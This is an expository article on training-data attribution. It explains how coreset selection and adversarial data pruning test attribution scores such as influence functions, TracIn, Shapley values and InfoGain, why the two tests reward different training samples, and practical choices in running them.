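# Coreset selection and adversarial data pruning as tests of training-data attribution

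## Training-data attribution and the two retraining tests

Training-data attribution estimates how much each example in a machine-learning model's training set contributed to the model's outputs or performance. An attribution method takes a trained model, its training data and one behaviour of interest, such as a single prediction, and gives every training example a score. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes uses that include choosing training data, tracing a language model's factual statements to their sources, defending against attacks on training data, and working out what data suppliers should receive.

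Researchers don't know the true contribution of each training example, so they test attribution scores by using them. Two of these tests use the scores to choose data for training a new model. The coreset selection test trains on only the highest-scored examples, and the attribution method does well if the new model performs well. The adversarial data pruning test trains on everything except those examples, and the method does well if the new model performs poorly. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other, because the highest-scored examples may contain most of what a model needs to learn but little that is missing from the rest of the data.

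### What an attribution score estimates

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose a neural network trained on it correctly labels a test photograph of a horse. This photograph is the query, the test input whose prediction an attribution method traces to the training examples. The network's loss on the query is low when it gives a high probability to "horse", and the method is used to identify which of the 50,000 training images made the loss low. Images of horses in a similar pose are likely candidates, while an image of a deer standing the same way may have raised the loss. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) found roughly this pattern in real data in *Datamodels*. The largest positive scores tended to go to similar-looking images of the query's own class, and the most negative ones to similar-looking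 images of other classes.

Retraining gives the question an exact meaning. Write D for the full training set, S for any set of examples in it, and L(q; D) for the loss on the query q of a model trained on D. The retraining counterfactual for S is

Δ(S) = L(q; D without S) − L(q; D)

To measure Δ(S), one deletes S, trains a new network from scratch by the same recipe, measures its loss on the horse photograph and subtracts the original loss. A positive result means the loss rose without S, so those images were helping, and a negative result means they were doing harm. When S holds a single image, Δ(S) is that image's leave-one-out value. Two networks trained on identical data still differ somewhat because training involves chance, so a careful measurement averages over several runs. Ilyas and colleagues averaged 100 networks per subset when they checked their predictions against actual training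 outcomes.

Computing Δ(S) for every S is infeasible, because a training set of 50,000 images has 2^50,000 subsets, a number with more than 15,000 digits. Even with fast hardware, testing only pairs of images would take too long. Ilyas and colleagues used eight A100 graphics processors and heavily optimised code to train 40,000 small networks a day, each on half of CIFAR-10. At that pace, deleting every possible pair of images would take 1.25 billion training runs and about 85 years. There is also no known shortcut for finding the single most influential set. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, note that a close variant of that search is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general algorithm for it is known, even when the model is a linear regression.

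Most methods therefore estimate one number per example and add the numbers up. The licence for adding comes from calculus. Instead of deleting an example, imagine lowering its weight in the training objective by a tiny amount and watching how the trained parameters move. For tiny changes the movement is proportional to the change in weight, and the movements due to different examples simply add. Extending this straight line until every example in S has weight zero gives

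Δ(S) ≈ (1/N) × the sum, over each example i in S, of g_q · H⁻¹ g_i

where N is the number of training examples, g_q is the gradient of the loss on the query (how that loss responds to a small change in each parameter), g_i is the same gradient for training example i, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the training loss. Every term in the sum involves one training example only. After one round of scoring, the estimated effect of any group is a sum, and finding the group with the largest estimated effect takes no more than a sort.

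The effects of actual retraining do not add up in this way. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that additivity comes from the first-order approximation, not from the retraining effect itself. In linear regression, Hu and colleagues proved that removing all c copies of an example changes a prediction by c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times as much as removing one copy, where h is the example's leverage, a measure of how far it pulls the fitted line towards itself. For two copies with leverage 0.4 each, the factor is six, whereas adding the individual effects gives two. Addition can also overestimate the effect, when removing a second example undoes part of what removing the first one did. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, observe that deleting a large group can move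 the parameters far enough to make the first-order estimate inaccurate. Both retraining tests act on groups of thousands of examples, so a poor result may come from adding the scores as well as from errors in the individual scores.

### The attribution methods in outline

The formula above is the influence function, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought to modern machine learning. Its obstacle is the Hessian. For a network with millions of parameters this matrix has trillions of entries, and inverting it directly is hopeless. Three approximations appear in the later comparisons:

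- LiSSA approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient by an iterative procedure, which has to start afresh for each query and can take hours.
- Arnoldi, the approach of *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021), estimates only the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian and their directions. Within that small space the matrix is diagonal, and inverting it is trivial.
- EK-FAC replaces the curvature with a structured approximation that is cheap to invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first work to use it for influence functions, on language models with at least 810 million parameters.

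TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) present in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoids the Hessian by tracking how the loss on the query changes whenever training uses a given example. One training step on example i moves the parameters against g_i, so the query's loss falls by roughly the step size times the dot product of g_q and g_i. TracIn adds up these products over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that gradients at a few checkpoints may poorly represent the whole course of training.

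Two simpler scores use only the finished model. GradDot is the dot product of the gradients g_q and g_i at the final parameters. GradCos also divides by the lengths of the two gradients, so that an example doesn't score higher just because its gradient is large. GradCos derives from a similarity measure in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021), which is based on how much a parameter change that alters the output for one input also alters the output for another. *Neural Random Projection* (2020) restates the same idea.

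*TRAK* (2023) introduced a variant of influence functions that compresses the gradients by random projection and treats the network as approximately linear in its parameters. According to the paper, the accuracy of that linear approximation limits the accuracy of the method. Averaging the scores over several models trained on the same data makes them more stable.

The remaining two methods replace the network's last layer with a simpler classifier whose output splits into one term per training example. Representer Points, from *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), retrains the last layer with a penalty on large weights. Each class score then equals a weighted sum of similarities between the query and the training examples. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes this method as more numerically stable than influence functions, but notes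 the drawback that it uses only the representation that reaches the final layer. DualDA fits a support vector machine (SVM) to the same representation. An SVM separates classes by the widest margin it can, and its solution depends only on the examples that lie on the margin or on the wrong side of it. All other examples receive a score of zero, so DualDA's scores are sparse, and an SVM setting controls how sparse.

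### How the two tests work

A score for the horse photograph applies only to that photograph. Both tests need one global score per training example, which combines the example's scores over many queries, for instance by averaging their absolute values over the test set. The tester then sorts the training set by global score and selects the top p percent as the set T. On CIFAR-10 with p = 10, T contains 5,000 images.

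For the coreset selection test, one trains a new model on the 5,000 images in T and measures its loss on the test set. A lower loss means the attribution method did better. For adversarial data pruning, one trains on the other 45,000 images and measures the same loss, but here a higher loss is better. Both tests otherwise use the same training setup as the original model.

Both results are cases of the retraining counterfactual, using the average loss on the test set instead of the loss on one query. Pruning measures Δ(T), which should be large, while coreset selection measures Δ for everything outside T, which should be small. Both tests use the same ranking, but pruning deletes 5,000 images and coreset selection deletes 45,000. Coreset selection therefore favours a representative subset, a small set of examples that together cover what a model would learn from the full training set, while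 pruning favours examples with unique information, which no remaining example supplies.

"Adversarial" here means that the tester picks which examples to delete with the aim of doing as much damage as possible. It does not refer to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a finished model. Hu and colleagues draw an analogy between adversarial examples and the search for the most influential subset, since both involve finding a worst case, but the subset search works on the training data and takes effect during training. The pruning test removes some images and leaves the remaining images and their labels unchanged.

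In its older and wider sense, a coreset is a tool for reducing the time, memory and energy that training takes. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as finding a subset much smaller than the full dataset such that a model trained on it generalises as well as one trained on everything. Many ways of building a coreset involve no attribution. One of them, k-center greedy, picks examples so that no point in the dataset lies far from a chosen one, and even a random sample can be competitive when the dataset is large and repetitive. The attribution test uses the same task to evaluate attribution scores, so the small model's performance matters only as evidence about the scores that selected its training data. An attribution method can therefore be informative without being the best available way to build a coreset.

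### Where the tests come from

*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) already included experiments that remove valuable data and retrain. It introduced Data Shapley, a data valuation method that scores each example by its Shapley value, the average of what the example adds over all orders in which the training set could be assembled. In one experiment, the training set was 1,000 patients from the UK Biobank, a large medical database, and the model predicted breast or skin cancer. Ghorbani and Zou deleted patients one at a time, starting with the most valuable, and retrained the model after each deletion. They concluded from the resulting accuracy curve that the patients with high values were crucial for prediction. Deleting the least valuable patients first improved the model.

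They also plotted accuracy as they added data, but unlike in a coreset selection test, the added patients were new. A second model estimated these patients' values from their resemblance to patients already scored, and they were added to the existing training set in the order of those estimates. Accuracy rose faster than it did when patients were added at random. The experiment supports using Data Shapley to decide what data to collect next, but it doesn't show whether the top-scored examples could train a model by themselves.

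Adversarial data pruning descends more directly from the datamodels work. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and fitted, for each test image, a linear formula that predicts the network's output from which training images were present. They used the formula to find small sets of training images on which a given prediction depended. For about half of a random sample of 300 test images, they estimated that deleting 250 or fewer chosen images, at most half a percent of the training set, would make the prediction wrong. Retraining confirmed the estimates for over 90% of the sample. Each deletion targeted the prediction for one test image, whereas adversarial data pruning makes a single deletion meant to worsen predictions across the whole test set. This is harder because the images that one prediction depends on may be irrelevant to another.

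The pairing of a removal test with a keeping test comes from research on input features, which scores the pixels of an image. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, took methods that rank pixels by importance, replaced the top-ranked pixels of every training and test image with a uniform colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. A good ranking should reduce the new network's accuracy more than a random one. With a random 90% of pixels blanked out, networks retrained on ImageNet, a large image collection, still reached 63.53% accuracy, compared with 76.68% on intact images. A network that had not been retrained fell to 0.5%, mostly because the altered images were very different from those it was trained on. After retraining, removing the pixels ranked highest by three widely used methods reduced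 accuracy less than removing random pixels.

In an appendix, Hooker and colleagues tried the reverse, keeping the top-ranked pixels and blanking out the rest, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the dual of removal. All the methods scored within a narrow range, and they considered keeping an easier task and a weaker test. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, prefer keeping. In their analysis, removal tests whether a method has found all the features relevant to the task, including those the original network never used but a retrained network can use instead, while keeping tests only whether the chosen features matter to the model's decisions.

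Neither verdict automatically applies to training data. Blanking out pixels also alters the test images, whereas deleting training examples leaves the test set unchanged. But the objection to removal still applies, because a model retrained after pruning can learn from near-copies of the deleted examples, which may make a correct attribution look worthless.

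## Why the two tests reward different samples

A small invented training set shows how near-copies make the two tests reward different samples. It has 95 examples in seven clusters of near-duplicates, and a model learns the same thing from any member of a cluster. Each cluster's weight is the share of the test set that a model gets right only if it has trained on at least one member. Performance is the total weight of the clusters with at least one member in the training set. Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026) use the same kind of cluster model in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* to analyse methods for valuing training data.

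Cluster A has 60 examples and a weight of 0.60. Cluster B has 30 examples and a weight of 0.30. The remaining five examples, the singles, each form their own cluster with a weight of 0.02. For example, A could be 60 almost identical photographs of a brown horse, where 60% of the test queries show such a horse. Training on all 95 examples gives a performance of 1.00.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

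Deleting one member of A leaves 59 others that provide the same information, so performance stays at 1.00 and the leave-one-out value is 0. The same holds for every member of B. Deleting a single lowers performance by 0.02, because nothing else covers its part of the test set. The leave-one-out values of all 95 examples add up to only 0.10, so they don't account for most of the model's performance.

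The Shapley value shares out the rest. Suppose the training set grows one example at a time, in random order. A member of A adds 0.60 if it arrives before the other 59 and adds nothing if it arrives later. Each of the 60 is equally likely to come first, so the average contribution is 0.60/60 = 0.01. The same reasoning gives a general formula:

Shapley value = weight of the cluster / number of examples in the cluster

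Members of B therefore also get 0.30/30 = 0.01, and the singles get 0.02. The 95 values add up to 1.00, the performance of the full training set. Brajovic and colleagues prove the formula and derive from it that if every cluster makes up the same proportion of the training set as of the test set, all examples have the same Shapley value, so a ranking by that value is arbitrary. Members of A and B already tie at 0.01, although one member of A adds twice as much performance as one member of B when it is the only training example.

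A related measure, the Banzhaf value, averages an example's contribution over all subsets of the other examples, weighted equally. Almost every subset already contains some member of a large cluster, so the value falls exponentially with cluster size. Members of B get about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and members of A about 10⁻¹⁸, so the heaviest cluster ranks last.

All three measures rank the singles first, which is correct for a pruning test that removes five examples. Five removals cannot exhaust A or B, so performance falls only by 0.02 for each single removed. Removing all five singles therefore lowers performance the most, from 1.00 to 0.90.

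Training on those five alone gives 0.10, while five random examples have an expected performance of about 0.86. The random five include a member of A with probability 99.4%, a member of B with probability 86%, and any given single with probability 5%. The best possible five are one member of A, one member of B and three singles, which reach 0.96.

| Five examples | Training on them alone | Training on the other 90 |
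|---|---|---|
| The five singles | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| One from A, one from B, three singles | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Five from A | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Five at random (expected) | 0.86 | 0.995 |

The leave-one-out and Shapley values in this example are exact, so a method that estimated either of them perfectly would still fall far below the random baseline in coreset selection. A failure there is therefore not in itself evidence of inaccurate scores. Brajovic and colleagues observed something similar on CIFAR-10 when they deleted the images with the lowest estimated Banzhaf values and retrained on the rest. They estimated the values from either 1,000 or 10,000 trained models, and more models should give more accurate estimates. Both sets of values beat random deletion until about half the images were gone. After that, the values from 10,000 models did much worse than random deletion, while the values from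 1,000 models stayed slightly ahead.

The five examples in the second row of the table beat a random five on both tests, so a method can pass both, but it cannot be the best possible on both.

### No ranking is best for both tests

The proof depends only on the top-ranked example. In a coreset selection test of size one, the best choice is a member of A, which gives 0.60, compared with 0.30 for a member of B and 0.02 for a single (an example alone in its cluster). In a pruning test of size one, the best choice is a single, because removing any other example does not reduce performance. No example is both a member of A and a single, so every ranking falls short of the optimum on at least one test. The same argument applies to any training set in which the example that is most useful on its own has an exact substitute and some other example has none.

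Even the pruning test has no ranking that is best at every size. With 60 removals, removing all of A does the most damage, leaving 0.40. Removing the five singles, all of B and 25 members of A leaves 0.60, because the 35 remaining horses still cover the queries about horses. The best ranking for 60 removals must therefore put A in its first 60 places, but the best ranking for five removals must start with the five singles. The leave-one-out ranking starts with the singles and then has 90 examples tied at zero. At size 60 it leaves 0.60 if the tie-break removes all of B and 0.90 otherwise. A pruning result at one size is therefore weak evidence of how the same ranking would do at another.

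Coreset selection is simpler in this model, because a ranking that starts with one member of A, one member of B and the five singles is optimal at every size. On real data, however, Brajovic and colleagues searched separately for the best 5%, 10% and 15% of a training set to keep, and accuracy peaked sharply at the size each selection was optimised for. In their comparison across six datasets, the larger selections mostly contained the smaller ones, which qualifies this result.

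The conflict disappears if every example has a fixed score and performance rises with the sum of the scores in the training set. Keeping the k highest-scored examples then gives the largest possible sum, and removing the same k leaves the smallest, so one ranking is optimal for both tests at every size. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that ranking by Shapley value selects the best data for this class of performance functions. The cluster model falls outside the class because how much a horse photograph helps depends on whether the training set already contains another.

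### What a global score leaves out

In the cluster model, an exact attribution for one query would identify the query's cluster, since only members of that cluster could receive credit. A global score averages over queries and loses this information, so two examples with the same score may be copies of each other or may cover different parts of the test set.

Wang and colleagues show what Shapley values leave out with an example of three data suppliers and a test set drawn equally from three sources. In the first scenario, each supplier holds data from a different source. In the second, suppliers 1 and 2 hold the same data, covering two sources, and supplier 3 covers the third. Every supplier has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both scenarios. Suppliers 1 and 2 together cover 2/3 of the test set in both, but suppliers 1 and 3 cover 2/3 in the first and all of it in the second, so the Shapley values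 alone cannot determine which pair to choose. The paper generalises this into a theorem that, in the worst case, any rule that compares two training subsets by Shapley values alone does no better than guessing. The theorem also applies to leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

The theorem allows any relation between data and performance, but actual learning problems are more regular. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* and identify more precisely where Shapley values fail. They consider whether a model gets a single validation example right, and assume that each training example either never hurts that prediction or never helps it. Under this assumption, which their data rarely violated, the sum of a subset's Shapley values predicts its actual performance well. The sum does not reliably predict accuracy over a whole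 validation set, because different validation examples need different training data. Duplicates, or examples from a single class, can then all have high values and crowd other useful data out of the selected subset. On this account, most of the failure comes from combining many queries into one score, which both retraining tests require.

Global scores can still do well in coreset selection when the data vary in quality. Wang and colleagues consider a training set with clean and bad examples in which replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers performance. Ranking by Shapley value then puts all the clean examples first, and no other subset of the same size performs better than the set of clean examples. A coreset selection test on noisy data may therefore reward a method for avoiding wrong labels, even if it ignores redundancy.

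### What the cluster model leaves out

A real network learns more from 60 photographs of horses than from one, though later photographs add less than earlier ones, and real clusters overlap at their edges. The simplified model replaces this gradual curve with a single step, so it exaggerates both how useless a second copy is and how much is lost when the last copy is removed. It also has no training noise, so a difference of 0.02 is exact in the model. In practice, Brajovic and colleagues note that noise and the remaining data often hide the effect of omitting one example.

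The model also contains no harmful examples. In real data, a mislabelled image that is the only one of its kind can have a large effect on the network's predictions and make its performance worse.

The model also excludes synergy, where examples are worth more together than separately. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) gives the extreme case of two observations that are each uninformative about a target but together determine it. Synergy has the opposite effect to redundancy on the two kinds of retraining. Removing either observation destroys the whole benefit, so each one's leave-one-out value equals the full benefit. Adding only one of them provides no benefit, so nothing favors choosing either first when a coreset is built one example at a time.

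### InfoLoss and InfoGain

The cluster model measures performance in steps. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, describe the same contrast in terms of uncertainty, which changes gradually. Write f_q for the model's output on the query q, and H for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. They define two scores for a set S of training examples:

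InfoLoss(S) = H(f_q | D without S) − H(f_q | D)

InfoGain(S) = H(f_q) − H(f_q | S)

InfoLoss is how much uncertainty about the query rises when S is missing from the full training set D, which corresponds to pruning. InfoGain is how much that uncertainty falls when an untrained model trains on S alone, which corresponds to coreset selection.

A trained network gives one definite output, so it has no entropy to measure. Tailor and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose outputs jointly follow a normal distribution. The similarity k(i, j) between two inputs is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output on them. For a normal distribution, entropy depends only on the variance. If v(S) is the variance of f_q after training on S, and v(∅) is the variance before any training, the definitions become

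InfoLoss(S) = ½ log [v(D without S) / v(D)]

InfoGain(S) = ½ log [v(∅) / v(S)]

These variances depend on the inputs and on an assumed noise level σ², the variance of the random error in each label, but not on the labels themselves. Mislabeling an image therefore does not change its score, and neither score can be used to tell helpful images from harmful ones.

The cluster example can be redone in these terms. Suppose that every member of a cluster is an exact copy of the queries in that cluster, that different clusters are unrelated, and that each output has a variance of 1 before training. After training on m copies, the variance is 1/(1 + m/σ²). With σ² = 0.1, one member of A has an InfoGain of ½ log 11, or about 1.2 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), on a query about horses. Its InfoLoss is only 0.008 nats, because 59 copies remain. For a single, both scores are 1.2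 nats on its own queries. Weighting by the share of queries in each cluster gives these global scores:

| Example | InfoGain | InfoLoss |
|---|---|---|
| One member of A | 0.72 | 0.005 |
| One single | 0.024 | 0.024 |

InfoGain ranks the member of A first by a factor of thirty, and InfoLoss ranks the single first by a factor of about five.

#### Submodularity and the greedy guarantee

Both scores apply to whole sets, and the practical way to find a high-scoring set is a greedy search, which repeatedly adds whichever example improves the score most. A greedy search works well when the score is submodular, meaning that returns diminish. Formally, for every set S inside a larger set T and every example x outside T,

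F(S with x) − F(S) ≥ F(T with x) − F(T)

If F is submodular and never decreases as the set grows, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best attainable score. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) applies this guarantee to choosing observations. Performance in the cluster model is submodular because a second member of A adds nothing once the first is included. A greedy search for five examples picks one from A, one from B and three singles, which achieves the optimal score of 0.96.

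Removal has the opposite structure, with increasing returns. The first 59 removals from A cause no loss, and the last causes a loss of 0.60. A greedy search for the most damaging 60 examples starts with the five singles. After that, there are 90 candidates that each cause no loss when removed alone, so the search has no basis for concentrating on A. InfoLoss is likewise not submodular, and a greedy search for it has no guarantee. Tailor and colleagues give this as one reason for moving to InfoGain, and the other is that InfoLoss requires calculations over nearly the whole training set.

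InfoGain is not submodular in general, so it does not always have the 63% guarantee that they claim. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) had already given a counterexample for information gain, and showed that submodularity holds if the observations are independent of one another once the target is known. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) gives a counterexample with normal distributions, which InfoGain uses. The target is the sum of two independent quantities and some noise. If all three have a variance of 1, the second quantity provides 0.20 nats of information about the target on its own but 0.35 nats once the first is known, because less of the target's other variation remains to obscure it. The paper also notes that a well-known submodularity proof for Gaussian processes concerns information about all unobserved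 locations and does not apply to one fixed target.

InfoGain about a single fixed query is not always submodular. If the query's gradient is the sum of the gradients of two unrelated training examples, the second example selected adds more InfoGain than the first. The guarantee does hold for the exact copies in the cluster example, whose label errors are independent once the true output is known. For a real network, it is safer to treat the greedy search as a heuristic.

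#### When the two scores agree

Lemma 1 of the paper gives a condition under which InfoLoss and InfoGain select the same examples. For a fixed query and a fixed number of examples in S, as the noise variance σ² grows without limit, both scores approach

(sum over each example i in S of k(i, q)²) / (2 k(q, q) σ²)

with a remaining error that shrinks in proportion to 1/σ⁴. If exactly one set of the given size maximises the sum, both scores are highest for that set once σ² is large enough. Tailor and colleagues checked the approximation on two classes of CIFAR-10 with a small network. From σ² = 10,000 upwards, the sets chosen by InfoGain captured nearly all the InfoLoss that a greedy search for InfoLoss itself could find.

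The limiting formula is a plain sum over examples because each label is so unreliable that even the sixtieth photograph of the same horse counts about as much as the first. In the cluster example with σ² = 10,000, one member of A has an InfoGain of 0.0000500 nats on a query about horses and an InfoLoss of 0.0000497 nats, and both scores rank A above the singles. The two scores agree because redundancy no longer matters, whereas the retraining tests reward different samples when it does. The lemma therefore doesn't show that one selection will pass both tests on a dataset full of near-copies. In the paper's coreset selection test on CIFAR-10, InfoGain did much better than InfoLoss.

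### Unique information in trained networks

Experiments from 2020 and 2021 looked for unique information in real image collections before the two retraining tests were used together. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) measures how far a network memorises each training image. Its memorisation score is the probability that the network predicts the image's given label when the image is in the training set, minus the same probability when it is not. This is a leave-one-out value with the image as its own query. The score is high when the network does not learn to predict that label from the rest of the data, either because the image is unusual or because its label is wrong.

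Measuring each image's memorisation directly would have taken millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared those trained on a given image with those trained without it. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The memorised images contained more information that the network could not learn from other images, but the margin over random removal was under one point.

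A narrower selection had a larger effect for its size. On CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image made a correct prediction on one test image substantially more likely. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. The 888 test images in the pairs accounted for 2.38 points of this 2.54-point loss, and 774 of them depended strongly on only one training image, so the loss came mostly from separate effects on individual test images. A set of such training images can therefore be valuable in a pruning test without covering much of what a model learns from the full training set.

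Two features of the experiment probably enlarge the effect. The experiment selected samples using the same test images it later used to measure the damage. The strongest pairs were also almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, because of how the collection was put together.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a version that needed less compute, in which they kept a trained network's representation fixed and retrained only the last layer. They found 38 images with a memorisation score above 0.25 this way, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The fixed representation had already placed the memorised images close to others of their class. Representer Points and DualDA also score examples from a fixed representation, so they could miss some unique information for the same reason.

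Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information*, measured how much the network's predictions change when one example is absent from training. Their score for predictions is

(1 / 2σ²) × the average, over new inputs, of the squared change in the network's output

Here σ² is the variance of small noise added to the outputs. Without this noise, the information-theoretic quantity would be infinite for a training procedure that always gives the same result. Estimating the change from a linear approximation of the network avoids retraining for every example.

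The score counts any change in the output, whether it helps or not. When 10% of the labels were randomised, the mislabelled examples had higher scores on average than the correctly labelled ones. Rarity also raised the score. In a "pets" class with 4,000 dogs and 200 cats, the cats carried more unique information per example than the dogs.

Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on 1,000 handwritten fours and nines, then retrained it after removing the most informative, the least informative or randomly chosen examples. Over most of the range, removing the most informative examples did the most damage, and removing the least informative had little effect. But once more than 80% of the data was gone, a network trained on the few most informative examples did worse than one trained on an equal number of the least informative. They explain that the most informative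 examples included outliers, while the least informative were mostly typical digits.

Removing the least informative 80% is the same as coreset selection with the top 20%, so the experiment contained both tests. The ranking did well at pruning and poorly at selecting a small coreset. The cluster model predicts this, although the outliers are another cause, which the model doesn't include. The network did much better at high removal rates when the researchers recalculated the scores after every 5% of removals, which supports the role of redundancy. Deleting one copy of an example can make the remaining copy unique, and scores calculated only once miss this change.

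Later work found the same dependence on subset size with other scores. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) reports results for EL2N, which scores an image by how far a network's predictions early in training are from the correct label. With 10% of the images pruned, accuracy was 73.33% with EL2N and 72.71% with random selection. With 90% pruned, it was 7.75% with EL2N and 35.75% with random selection.

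*Diversity Without Labels* (2026) tested something close to the cluster model on real images. It duplicated every CIFAR-10 training image ten times and selected 25,000 images from the enlarged set. If all ten copies of a difficult image score alike, the top 25,000 contain only about 2,500 different images. Selection by AUM, Forgetting and EL2N, which rank images by their behaviour during training, led to accuracies 63.36, 32.50 and 63.65 percentage points lower than on the original data. Methods that also spread their selections across different kinds of image stayed within a few points of their original results.

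## How to run the two tests

Both tests start with one trained model and end with a series of retrained ones, and most choices that affect the result come in between. DualDA, the attribution method based on a support vector machine, has a detailed procedure. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method under an earlier name, and *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2025) added coreset selection and adversarial data pruning to the method's evaluation. Tailor and colleagues ran a coreset selection test for InfoGain and InfoLoss and made different choices at almost every step.

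### Choosing the queries

The tester needs two separate sets of labelled examples that the original model has not trained on, one to use as queries and one to evaluate the retrained models. Tailor and colleagues used 500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images as queries and measured accuracy on the rest. Yolcu and colleagues averaged the attribution scores over the test set and reported the retrained model's loss on the same set.

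If the two sets overlap, the selected training images may suit those test images better than new ones. Feldman and Zhang's removal experiments had the same weakness. Every attribution method benefits from the overlap, so the overlap probably distorts comparisons between methods less than comparisons with random subsets, which are chosen without using the test set.

A third set of data, separate from the training and test sets, is useful for choosing settings. InfoGain depends on an assumed noise level σ², and Tailor and colleagues tried values from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶ on held-out images, with three runs per value and the coreset size fixed at 500. Yolcu and colleagues list results for six sparsity settings of DualDA. Choosing the best of these six from the test results would favor DualDA over most of its competitors, which get only one attempt.

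A global score computed from too few queries can miss training images that matter to only a small part of the test set. Suppose 0.2% of the test set depends on one small cluster of training images. A random sample of 500 queries has a 37% chance of including none of those test images, in which case the cluster would get no credit. More queries reduce this risk but take longer to attribute. *DualView* reports that an influence function computed with LiSSA took about 785 seconds per CIFAR-10 query on one graphics processor, even when restricted to the last layer. At that rate, 500 queries take four and a half days. The DualView method needed 42 seconds of preparation and then three milliseconds per query.

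### Computing the attributions

The tester also has to decide which output to attribute. In the *DualView* experiments, Yolcu and colleagues attributed the output for the class that the network predicts. This differs from the true class only when the prediction is wrong. If the network labels a deer "horse", the training images with the highest scores for "horse" are those that produced the mistake, and a global score would count them as valuable, so the true class is the safer choice for tests that measure performance. In their coreset experiment, Tailor and colleagues followed TRAK and attributed log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label.

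The sign of the scores also needs checking. Deng and colleagues describe the usual convention, in which a positive score means that an example reinforces the behaviour and a negative score means that it works against it. Not all published formulas follow this. The influence function in the DualXDA evaluation starts with a minus sign, so an example that lowers the query's loss gets a negative value, while the TracIn formula has no minus sign. Ranking both from highest to lowest would put the most helpful examples first for TracIn and last for the influence function. A quick check is to use a training image as its own query. Training on an image normally helps the network predict that image's label, so the score should be positive.

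### Combining the scores

Attribution produces a table with one row per training example and one column per query. Write a(i, q) for the score of example i on query q. There are several ways to turn a row into one global score:

- The mean absolute score averages |a(i, q)| over the queries. Yolcu and colleagues use this rule.
- The signed mean averages a(i, q) itself, so positive and negative scores can cancel. Tailor and colleagues use it for the methods they compare with their own.
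- The highest score takes the largest a(i, q) over all queries.
- The best rank sorts the training examples separately for each query and takes the highest position that example i reaches in any of these lists.

A made-up table with five training images and four queries shows how much the result depends on the rule. Three of the queries are images of horses, one of them easy to classify, and the fourth is an image of a deer.

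| Training image | Easy horse | Hard horse 1 | Hard horse 2 | Deer | Mean absolute | Signed mean | Highest score | Best rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical horse | 1 | 6 | 6 | −1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 6 | 1 |
| Near-copy of it | 1 | 5 | 5 | −1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Unusual deer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 9 | 1 |
| Deer labelled "horse" | 0 | 1 | 1 | −14 | 4.0 | −3.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Plain horse | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

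A tester who selects two images by mean absolute score gets the mislabelled deer and the typical horse. Selecting by signed mean gives the typical horse and its near-copy, and selecting by highest score gives the unusual deer and the typical horse. With best rank, three images tie for the two places.

#### Absolute values and harmful examples

The mislabelled deer ranks first under the mean absolute score because it has a large effect on one query, although the effect is harmful. In coreset selection, the tester would then train on a wrong label. In the pruning test, deleting the image would probably improve the new model, which counts against the attribution method even though the method correctly identified the image as influential and harmful.

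The *DualView* experiments show that this can happen on a large scale. Yolcu and colleagues randomly changed the labels of some training images, ranked all training images by their summed absolute scores over the test set, and measured how early the mislabelled ones appeared. On their scale, the best possible result is 1 and a random ranking gets 0.5 on average. Influence functions reached 0.991 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 0.907 on CIFAR-10. Yolcu and colleagues used nearly the same ranking rule to detect bad labels in this evaluation and to measure the value of training images in the next.

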